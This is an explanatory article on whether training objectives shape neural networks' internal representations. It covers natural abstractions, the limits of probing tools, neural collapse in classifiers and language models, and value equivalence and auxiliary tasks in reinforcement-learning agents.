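# Does broad training make an AI system's representations independent of its goals?

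## What it means for a representation to depend on a goal

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list produced by the layer before it. These internal numbers are the network's representation of the input. Engineers choose an objective, which is a score to improve, such as the share of photographs labelled correctly or the points won in a game. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, then sets the rules that produce the representation by gradually adjusting the network's internal settings to improve that score. As a by-product, this procedure determines what the representation keeps about the world.

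Goal-relativity is the dependence of a representation on the task, reward or objective that shaped it. For example, training a network to name animal species rewards it for encoding the shape of an ear, but gives it little reward for encoding the weather in the background. Training it to forecast rain from the same photographs does the reverse.

The dependence is harder to see in general-purpose AI systems. A language model first goes through pretraining, a long stage with a broad objective, usually predicting the next word or word fragment across a vast body of text. Developers then train it further as an assistant. Predicting all kinds of text resembles having no particular goal, so one might expect pretraining to produce representations that depend little on any goal. AI safety researchers have a practical reason to care whether it does. If systems with different aims share the same concepts,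 people can hope to find their own concepts inside a machine and check how it uses them, but they may find little they recognise if each objective produces its own concepts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known argument for shared concepts comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) splits it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system carries all the information that matters far away from it. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought. Third, a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same summaries. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do takes only one number, the gear's angle of rotation, because noise swamps the other details before they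 can affect anything at a distance.

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that is relevant to a given question. Formally, f(X) is sufficient for predicting Y if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). When estimating a coin's bias from a hundred tosses, for example, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. Whether a summary is sufficient therefore depends on Y, and most of the dispute about goals is over who chooses Y.

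Wentworth's mathematics concerns the world more than the learner. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that it did not yet address which kinds of agent would converge. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the published theorems and found none that implied convergence between different learners. They granted that a summary's usefulness depends on what one needs to predict, but argued for convergence on the grounds that most systems need to predict similar things. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat must track where the cat is heading, but can ignore the movement of each hair.

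*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, describes two systems with different needs. Each can move a cursor and flip pixels on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Both see the whole grid, and both are limited to a short program. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other earns points for a white outer rim around a black central square. The first would presumably form a concept of "top half" and the second a concept of "rim", and neither would need the other's concept. In a reply beneath the essay, a defender of the hypothesis accepted that one standard way to refute it would be to show that systems with different goals fail to converge, at least if the systems have fairly general abilities.

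The two systems are a thought experiment; nobody trained them. The grid is also an easy case for the objection because nothing in it wipes information out. Every pixel stays visible and in place, so the goal alone determines what is worth tracking. Real physical processes can wipe information out, so the goal alone may not determine what is worth tracking there.

### Pressure and the single particle

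Martín Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, debated this point with Wentworth using the example of a box of gas. Pressure summarizes the motion of all the particles in one number. Soto suggested that pressure is useful only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

Wentworth disagreed. Suppose this person measures the gas now and wants to know where the particle will be much later. Repeated collisions between particles magnify any small error in the first measurement. Before long, the measurement gives no information about the particle's position beyond what pressure, temperature and volume already provide. So those three quantities remain, to a very good approximation, a sufficient statistic even for this odd goal.

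Soto was not satisfied and asked how tracking pressure helps, since knowing the gas's pressure gives almost no information about the particle's position. Wentworth answered that observers can't freely choose what to track. Their instruments have limited precision, which determines the states they can tell apart, and chaos then destroys all information except the large-scale quantities. Observers can only choose to discard more of what remains. If someone cares only about a fine digit of the particle's position, no available observation helps, and the best summary is an empty one.

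Soto then restated the position in a form that Wentworth accepted. An observer's senses let it make a limited set of distinctions, and a natural abstraction is a summary that preserves nearly all the information in that set. Observers with different senses may therefore have different natural abstractions. If the summary is defined by a quantity the observer wants to predict, the abstraction may also depend on the observer's goal. Wentworth also replied that sufficiently general agents end up tracking many abstractions, whatever their current goal.

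Physics and the senses set an upper limit on what a learner can usefully keep, and within that limit the goal determines how much to drop. An observer interested only in a gas's temperature can forget its volume, but wanting to know a particle's position does not make it predictable. With far more precise instruments, or a question about the next instant instead of the next minute, the limit would be higher and tracking the particle would make sense.

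### Retention, emphasis and readout

Soto and Wentworth were arguing about retention, meaning which information a representation keeps. If two photographs differ only in the colour of a mushroom's cap and a network represents them identically, the representation is invariant to cap colour, and no later step can recover the colour. Engineers often want invariance. For example, a program that identifies mushrooms should give the same answer when someone flips the photograph left to right.

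A goal can also change a representation's emphasis, meaning how finely and how prominently it encodes what it keeps. One network might record cap colour as a precise shade that accounts for much of the variation in its internal activity, while another might keep the same shade as one weak signal among thousands of stronger ones. Chan and colleagues point out that the theory of natural abstractions does not cover encoding, because it deals only with amounts of information. Their extreme case is a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Its output still contains all the information in the original. Two systems could therefore retain exactly the same facts without sharing any concept that either could recognise in the other.

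Readout is the way later computation uses the network's representations to produce an answer or an action. Two networks could have identical activity up to the last layer, where one treats a red cap as a warning and the other gives it no weight.

A training method can remove a representation's dependence on a goal in one of these respects and leave it in the others. Training on raw data might force a network to retain almost all the information but leave some features so faint that they have little effect. Later training on a narrow task might change little besides the readout. Evidence that two systems hold the same information is therefore weak evidence that they will generalise or act alike.

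A world model is internal information from which one can predict the state of an environment, or how it changes. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a strict definition for the simpler case of representing a state. In its example, a network converts a robot vacuum cleaner's camera images into motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function of its internal activity gives the robot's place on the floor plan. Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The same kind of simple function must not be able to extract this information directly from the camera image, because then the network would have learned nothing. Nor should the information be recoverable from the output, because then the task itself would have forced the network to represent it. The last condition matters for goal-relativity because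 finding a feature that the objective required is not evidence that the representation is independent of the objective.

### What the measuring tools miss

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, records the activity z at some layer, and fits a weighted sum, w·z + b, to predict a feature such as the cap's colour. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the layer contains the feature in a form that is easy to read out. If it fails, the feature may be missing, or the layer may contain it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

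A probe can also recover information that the network's output doesn't depend on. Suppose a network receives pictures of a ball and has two internal units, one whose value is the ball's size and one whose value is its distance from the left edge. The output is three times the first unit plus zero times the second. A probe recovers the ball's position perfectly, but changing the second unit would never change the output. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which later layers take their input from only one part of the activity and the world model is in the other part. They add that in a layer with many units, some weighted sum is likely to match some simple fact about the world by chance.

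In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense still scored 82.2% on one of the models, compared with 82.4% when the training data mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word encodings that the networks started with. When the researchers used random encodings instead, tense accuracy for the same type of model, trained on the full data, fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. A probe result reflects all of a network's training, and the latest objective may account for little of it.

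To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image network trained to count shapes. The network carries a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in that patch's activity from a picture with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer even though probes there recovered the count poorly, so a probe can also miss activity that the network uses.

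Even when a network does use a feature, a probe may point to the wrong part of its activity. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, an open language model already known to use such information. They fitted an ordinary probe to 8,000 names, took the activity for one person, and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in another decade. The model's guess at the birth decade should then have moved towards the second person's. Its average squared error was 13.7, exactly what it was with no edit at all. A probe with a penalty on large weights brought the error down to 7.1, despite predicting birth years less accurately on the data used to fit it. The explanation is a short formula. The weight that a probe gives to any independent direction of activity is

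weight = covariance with the feature / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies has a tiny denominator, so a slight chance correlation earns it an enormous weight.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on networks that control robots, gives a useful scale for such findings. A feature is weakly decodable if a probe works on new inputs of the kind used to fit it, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works on deliberately altered inputs. It is steerable only if the network acts on it. Weak decodability is evidence about retention, but only steerability is evidence about readout.

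A transfer test measures usefulness more directly. Researchers freeze a trained network, fit a small new output stage for a different task, and compare its score with other networks' scores. A low score may mean that the information is gone or only that it is hard to extract. The result also applies only to the tasks tested. If researchers instead train the whole network on the new task, it may build new features, so a high score is weaker evidence about the original representation.

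Other tools compare two networks without naming any feature. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, scores from 0 to 1 how similarly they arrange the same set of inputs. In its linear form, with X and Y as tables of the two networks' activity (one row per input, each column shifted to average zero), the score is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either network's activity, or rescaling all of it by one factor, leaves the score unchanged, which is convenient because separately trained networks have no reason to number their units alike.

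CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, so it can be high when one network has lost a feature and low when both networks retain every feature. Let a and b be two unrelated features of equal variance. If one network represents an input as (10a, b) and another as (10a, 0), the second has lost b completely, yet CKA is 0.99995. If the two representations are instead (10a, b) and (a, 10b), both networks retain both features in full, and a probe could read either feature from either network, but CKA is about 0.02.

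Nearest-neighbour overlap measures local structure instead. For each input, it counts how many of the k inputs with the most similar representations in one network are also among the k most similar in the other, where k is often about ten. This score does detect the missing feature. With enough inputs, many have nearly the same a, so the value of b determines which of them are closest in (10a, b), and the overlap with (10a, 0) falls towards zero. A pure change of emphasis still lowers the score, since (10a, b) and (a, 10b) would share only about one neighbour in eight. Much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that separately trained models are converging on one shared representation of reality, comes from scores of this kind. These scores depend on k and on the inputs chosen, and they don't measure how each network arranges inputs that are far apart.

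## Neural collapse and what classifiers discard

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Training doesn't reward it for distinguishing between inputs with the same correct label, so classification is a simple case for studying what a narrow objective removes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers trained past the point where they label the whole training set correctly. They found that the last-layer representations of each class shrink towards a single point during this stage, and called this shrinking neural collapse. It is unrelated to model collapse, the failure of generative models caused by feedback from their own output (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026).

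### Why the examples of a class converge

Let h be a photograph's last-layer representation, or its features for short. The network's final step computes a score w_c·h + b_c for each class c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c is a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. During training, a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the loss for each photograph is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

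When the training error reaches zero, the correct label has the highest score for every training photograph, but the loss is still above zero. For example, if the correct label has a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01, so further training keeps widening the gap between the correct score and the others. Making all the weights and features larger would widen the gap, but engineers usually add a penalty on large weights, which limits this growth. Training can instead widen the gap by moving each photograph's features in the direction that best separates its label from the rest. That direction depends only on the label, so it is the same for every photograph in the class.

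A simplified model makes the argument exact. The unconstrained feature model leaves out the network's earlier layers and lets the features of each training example take any values. The quantity to minimise is

average of ℓ(Whᵢ + b, yᵢ) + α‖W‖² + β · average of ‖hᵢ‖²,

where hᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of example i, ℓ is the loss, W holds all the weights, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. Suppose the examples of one class have different features with mean m, and replace each of them by m. The loss is convex, which means that the loss at an average point is never more than the average of the losses, so the first term cannot rise. The weights stay the same. The last term falls, because within the class

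average of ‖hᵢ‖² = ‖m‖² + average of ‖hᵢ − m‖²,

and the replacement removes the final part. Any arrangement with variation inside a class therefore has a better alternative, and the best arrangement has no such variation.

The proof relies on two simplifications. First, the model leaves out the photographs, so it cannot capture any influence of their content, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) pointed out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* Second, the model penalises the features directly, whereas ordinary training penalises the weights and so limits the features only indirectly. Xu and Liu (2023) proved in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* that the penalty on features is essential. Without it, if there are more features than classes, the variation within a class can be arbitrarily large at the same loss, as long as it lies in directions that the weights ignore.

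### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues reported that four things happen together as training continues:

- The features of each class's training examples converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall average, become equal in length and as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart and ten are about 96 degrees apart.
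- The weights w_c line up with the class means.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

They also proved that once the class means have this symmetric arrangement and all variation within classes is gone, an optimal final step must have weights aligned with the means and must choose the nearest mean. To measure the variation, they used

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall average, † is a form of matrix inverse that leaves out directions in which Σ_B is zero, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For two classes with means at −1 and +1 along a single direction, the between-class variance is 1. If the within-class variance is 0.01, the measure is 0.01/2 = 0.005.

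The experiments covered 480 networks across three designs and seven image collections. The ratio kept falling well after the networks had reached zero error. Accuracy on new images usually improved over the same period, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for one design.

### Dogs and cats under one label

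Suppose a network learns only the labels "animal" and "vehicle". Its objective rewards telling dogs from trucks, but not dogs from cats. Under complete collapse, every dog and every cat has the same last-layer features m, so a linear probe for "dog" outputs the same number, w·m + b, for all of them. If half the animals are dogs and half are cats, the probe is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A more powerful probe would do no better, because it would also get the same input for every animal. The features are a minimal sufficient statistic for the label, meaning they keep only the information needed to predict it.

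*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives a similar example, with ten kinds of image grouped under two labels, five kinds to each. If the features of all the images collapse to two points, one for each label, a ten-way classifier built on those features must give the same answer for every image at a point. It can therefore be right about at most one of the five kinds there, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

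Real networks only approach the 20% ceiling, because it assumes that new images collapse as fully as training images, and Hui and colleagues found that they do not. They trained three network designs on five image collections until the training loss was close to zero. Variation within classes usually became very small on the training images, but in every case it stayed much larger on the test images. New images also can't all land on the point for their correct class for training sets of every size, because a network trained on ten photographs would then have to be a perfect classifier.

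### Whether collapse harms transfer

If a classifier's features keep only its own labels, they should transfer badly to other tasks, yet in practice engineers often reuse such features successfully with only a few new labelled examples. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argued that collapse helps to explain this success. Their measure for two classes is

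V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖m₁ − m₂‖²),

where Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of the features within each class and m₁ and m₂ are the class means. A small V means two tight, well-separated clusters, which a few examples are enough to locate.

The proof has three steps. First, if V is small on the training examples, it is small on new examples of the same classes, given enough examples per class. Second, if V is small for many source classes, it should be small for new classes, provided both sets of classes are random draws from the same distribution and the features keep every pair of class means a minimum distance apart. Third, when a program assigns inputs to the nearest of k new class means, each estimated from n examples, its expected error is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples of each, this bound is lower than the error rate of random guessing only if V is below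 about 0.01.

The minimum distance is a strong assumption, because if there are infinitely many possible classes and the features are bounded, some class means must be arbitrarily close together. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) acknowledged this problem in a follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, and proved error bounds that need only the distances between the source classes. These bounds still assume that old and new classes come from the same distribution, and the paper describes them as typically loose.

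In the 2021 experiments, Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen source classes and tested the frozen features on new classes, five at a time. With more source classes, the new classes formed tighter clusters and accuracy on them rose, even though the harder training task made the source classes themselves collapse less.

Hui and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the original labels are very coarse. They trained one network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and another to sort photographs into animals and objects, saving copies at different stages of training. They then trained each copy further to recognise the individual digits or the eight kinds of animal and object. The more collapsed copies ended up less accurate. This agrees with the dog and cat example, but those copies had also trained for longer, so something else about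 long training might be responsible. The digit test used only 100 images, so a single image changed the accuracy by one percentage point. The second stage also adjusted the whole network, so its results do not directly measure what the last layer had kept.

A larger study varied the loss function instead. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained eight ImageNet networks with each of nine losses. They measured class separation as

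R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

with distance defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between two feature lists. R² would be 1 under complete collapse. They then froze the features and fitted a linear classifier for each of eight other image collections. The table gives results for five of the losses, with a collection of car models as the new task.

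| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Cars, frozen features | Cars, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the standard loss) | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

The effect was largest for cars, but the pattern was general. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average accuracy on the new tasks (rank correlation −0.93). Kornblith and colleagues also ran a comparison that varied only the temperature of one loss, which avoids comparing very different formulas. Raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.08 left accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, at about 77.6%, while class separation (R²) rose from 0.634 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars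 fell from 38.6% to 25.7%.

The exception was pet breeds, where features with slightly more separation than those from the standard loss did slightly better. Of the 37 breeds in that collection, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Features with more separation were also better for relearning the ImageNet labels from a limited number of photographs.

These findings are consistent because the effect of separation depends on how the new task relates to the old labels. Separation helps when the labels are the same. It can also help with new labels of the same kind if the original list was long and varied, as Galanti and colleagues assume. It hurts when the new task depends on differences within an old class. For example, telling dogs from cats after training on "animal" and "vehicle" violates the assumptions of the 2021 proof. Two labels are too few to represent the range of possible classes, and dogs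 and cats have the same mean under complete collapse, which makes the denominator of V zero.

The way researchers measure collapse also affects the answer. Xu and Liu repeated the temperature experiment and found that four different measures all linked more collapse to worse transfer. When they instead added a term to the loss that directly controlled the similarity of features within a class, the relationship reversed for three of the measures. The exception was their own,

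VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B),

where Σ_T is the covariance of all the features and the rank is the number of independent directions in which the class means differ. A lower value means more collapse, and lower values went with worse transfer in both experiments. Stretching the features in one direction leaves this score unchanged, just as it leaves unchanged the best result that an unpenalised linear probe can reach. The other three measures can change when the features are merely stretched, so they partly measure emphasis instead of retention.

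### Structure left inside the clusters

Even when the training examples of a class seem to have collapsed, the small differences that remain can contain a lot of information. Yang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and merged the categories into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a network on the five merged labels until its features formed five tight clusters. They then used a program to split the training images in each cluster into two groups, without using the original labels. A linear probe fitted to these ten groups identified the original categories of new images with over 93% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels.

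The training objective had therefore changed what the features emphasized far more than what they contained. The difference between an airplane and a dog had become tiny compared with the differences between the five clusters, but it was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training images, and a probe could still find it. Early in training, the features had formed ten clusters matching the original categories, which later merged into five.

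Differences between categories that share a label survive more easily when the pairing is arbitrary. Airplanes and dogs look so different that a network probably has to detect them separately before it can give them the same label. Yang and colleagues also tested a similar collection with 100 categories in 20 natural groups. Within the vehicle group, the features still separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but bicycles overlapped with motorcycles. Crabs also overlapped with lobsters. When the researchers grouped the 100 categories at random, the features separated them much better. Dogs and cats labeled "animal" are more like the natural groups, so more of the difference between them may disappear. The network's design also matters, since the leftover structure appeared in two common designs but not in a third, VGG.

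The usual measure of variation within classes, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), leaves out every direction in which the class means do not differ. When Xu and Liu trained a network on ImageNet, the variation within classes fell steadily in the directions that separate the class means, but grew in the remaining directions. They did not test whether the variation in those remaining directions includes useful differences between members of a class or is just noise.

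### Earlier layers

Earlier layers may keep information that the last layer discards. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare networks trained with different losses, and found that the networks were similar through most of their layers and clearly different only in about the last third. CKA can miss the loss of a weak feature, but the transfer results also suggest that earlier layers keep some of this information. When the researchers retrained the whole network on cars, all five losses in the table gave about 91% accuracy, even though accuracy with frozen features had ranged from 15% to 60%. Retraining can build new features, so this shows only that the lost accuracy was easy to recover, not that the earlier layers had kept everything.

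Collapse can also spread to earlier layers. Once the last layer has settled, the same pressure may act on the layer before it, and then on the one before that. Hui and colleagues called this cascading collapse and looked for it in a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 images of digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most completely, the middle layer collapsed later and less completely, and the first layer collapsed least. They presented this single experiment as preliminary, and could not tell whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse completely or stop at some level of variation. Galanti and colleagues also found clustering in lower layers, though less than in the last.

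### Collapse in language models

Predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) is also a classification task, with each token in the vocabulary as a class. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse, and language modelling meets none of them. For example, the number of classes should be at most one more than the number of features, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the number of features in the models they studied. The classes should also be equally common, but some tokens appear far more often than others. Training should continue well past zero error, but developers usually stop after a few passes through the text.

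The remaining condition is that similar inputs should have the same label, and this is the most important difference between language modeling and image classification. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, over half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The best a model can do from those words alone is give the comma a probability of about 75% and divide the rest among the alternatives. Another passage might make a comma almost certain. If a model represented both passages by the same point because a comma came next, it would have to give them the same probabilities, and its loss would be higher. Ambiguity in text therefore favors keeping differences that an image classifier could drop because each photograph has a fixed label.

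Wu and Papyan trained hundreds of small language models on these stories, with between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters and a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. Larger models and longer training brought partial collapse. Contexts followed by the same token formed tighter clusters, the cluster means spread out more evenly, and the model's prediction agreed more often with the nearest cluster mean. The fourth property, alignment between each token's weights and its cluster mean, did not develop with size.

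Models with more collapse also predicted new text better. To separate this from the effect of size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training text. Cluster tightness explained about 19% of the variation in the copies' loss on new text, and agreement with the nearest mean explained about 49%. Both results concern token prediction, the task the models were trained on. In the image experiments, separation could also help on the original task. Wu and Papyan did not test the models on other tasks or measure collapse in their intermediate layers.

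## What reward-trained agents keep, with and without auxiliary tasks

Classifiers learn from a correct answer for every example, but in reinforcement learning the main feedback is a number called the reward. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward and observes a new state, and the cycle repeats. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training changes the agent's policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

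Some agents also learn a model of the environment, which predicts the reward and next state for each action, so that they can compare plans before acting. The model only has to predict enough about the next state to give the right value estimates, so the goal can affect what the model covers.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model can get wrong without affecting the values. Many planning methods start with a guess v at the value of every state and improve it with the Bellman update,

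T_π v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where a is an action that the policy π chooses in state s, r(s, a) is the reward and s′ is the next state. Repeating the update turns any initial guess into the true values for π. The agent's model supplies r and s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V. They may disagree about everything else.

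For example, suppose a robot can move left, right, up or down on a five-by-five grid and earns a reward only in the right-hand column. If a policy chooses moves based only on the column, its values also depend only on the column. The column after a move depends only on the old column and the move. A model that tracks only the column therefore gets every update right for these policies.

If we add a reward for reaching the top row, V must include functions that depend on the row. Let v be 1 in the top row and 0 elsewhere, let γ be 0.9, and suppose the robot moves up from the row just below the top. Leaving aside any immediate reward, the correct update is 0.9. A model with no information about the row can only give each of the five rows equal probability, so its update is 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18.

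A model that tracks both coordinates can still be wrong about the dynamics. For example, a gust of wind might be equally likely to move the robot one cell right and one cell up or to leave it in place, while the model predicts that the wind is equally likely to move it one cell right or one cell up. The model would still give the correct average for any function that adds a value for the column to a value for the row. A reward for being in one particular cell could reveal the error.

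Each new policy or function adds a condition, so the class of value-equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. Grimm and colleagues also proved a bound on its size. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, and the rewards are known, the class has at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions, where m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. When m = |A| and k = |S|, this is zero and only the true dynamics remain. On the grid, that takes four policies, such as one for always moving in each direction, and 25 functions.

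The functions must be independent because one that is a weighted sum of others in the set adds no new condition, so even a thousand different functions of the column would leave the row unconstrained. Training on many goals therefore narrows the choice of model only if the goals differ in the right ways.

Value equivalence allows an agent to drop some information but doesn't require it, because the true model belongs to every one of these classes. A network with plenty of capacity might keep that information. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with the usual method of fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible, using models of restricted capacity on small control problems. Planning with the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially when the restriction was tight, because a small model trained to predict everything uses some of its capacity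 on details that don't affect the values.

### What MuZero's model predicts

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, a well-known agent with a model of this kind. One part of the network turns an observation, such as a board position, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an action, and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. A third part outputs a policy and a value for any hidden state. MuZero chooses a move by using these parts to search through possible sequences of actions.

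He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe the training. The procedure takes a stretch of real play and runs the model forward for a few steps with the same actions. At each step, it penalises three errors:

- The predicted reward should match the real one.
- The predicted policy should match how often the search tried each action.
- The predicted value should match the rewards that followed, plus the search's estimate of the value a few steps later.

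No term in the loss penalises the model for failing to reconstruct the board or the screen. The hidden states can follow any internal rules that get these three predictions right.

Grimm and colleagues interpret this as an approximate form of value equivalence, and suggest that MuZero performs well partly because its training covers many policies and functions. Jinke He and colleagues tested how close MuZero's trained model comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted over several steps with the true total.

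For the agent's own policy, predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but the error grew with the number of steps. The researchers also tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. In all three, the less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors about policies the same agent learned later.

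These errors limited planning. MuZero's search normally favours actions that its learned policy already rates highly. He and colleagues removed this preference and estimated the value of later positions by random play inside the model. Planning then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the game's true rules.

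The experiments don't distinguish between two possible causes of the errors. The training targets may never have required the model to track what determines the results of unusual actions. Or the agent may have taken those actions so rarely that any model trained on its play would have seen few examples. He et al. suggest that a model trained to reconstruct observations might generalise better from little data, but they did not test one. Even if the second explanation is right, the goal still matters because it shapes the policy, which determines what data the agent collects.

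### Auxiliary tasks

Adding a second reward to the grid made the row worth tracking. Developers can get a similar effect with auxiliary tasks, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as extra predictions the agent makes from its representation during training. Each task has its own output stage, but training on its errors also changes the shared representation. The tasks are most useful when rewards are rare, because they provide feedback at steps where the reward provides none.

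*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) presented UNREAL, an influential early agent trained with auxiliary tasks. It played first-person games in three-dimensional mazes from the screen image alone. One auxiliary task divided the image into a 20-by-20 grid and trained the agent to estimate which actions would change each cell's pixels the most. Another trained it to predict the next reward from three recent frames, with rewarding moments oversampled to make up half the examples. The agent also practised estimating values on stored experience. On 13 game levels, these additions raised the average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and the agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match the best score of the version without them.

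A broader target did not always help. On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared learning to control pixel changes with predicting those changes and reconstructing the whole image. Control worked best and reconstruction worst. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary task. The researchers suspected that it made the network focus on irrelevant scenery, because the objects that bring rewards are rarely visible. If so, reconstruction made the representation less dependent on the reward but worse for earning it. The experiment measured only game scores, so it doesn't show which features each version kept.

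In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) analysed how auxiliary tasks shape features. In their simplified agent, the estimated values are Φw, where Φ lists the features of every state and w holds the output weights. The size of each update to the features depends on w. If rewards are almost always zero, the agent can predict them well by making w tiny, and the features then almost stop changing.

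Now add many auxiliary tasks, each of which assigns a random reward to every state and asks for the resulting values. With fixed random output weights, and in the limit of infinitely many tasks, the features converge to

Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹Z = Z + γPZ + γ²P²Z + …,

where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, I is the identity matrix and Z is a table of random numbers. Each feature is the value function for one random reward. It adds up the random numbers of the states that the agent is likely to visit, and gives less weight to later visits. Two states therefore tend to have similar features if the agent usually goes on from them to the same places, whatever the real reward is.

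Lyle and Rowland also proved that the main directions in which these features vary are the best choice, on average, for predicting values under an unknown reward. The proof assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Real goals may not fit this assumption, but the result describes one way to choose features for many goals without knowing them in advance.

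Some dependence on the goal remains because P describes movement under the agent's own policy. In terms of value equivalence, the random rewards provide many functions but only one policy. They constrain what happens on average when the agent follows that policy, but they don't determine the effect of each action separately.

Some extra tasks add nothing. If the real reward is always zero, predicting it through many separate outputs shrinks the features towards zero. In the same limit of many outputs, predicting the values of several policies shapes the features as if there were one averaged policy, unless the output weights for each policy start perpendicular to those for the others.

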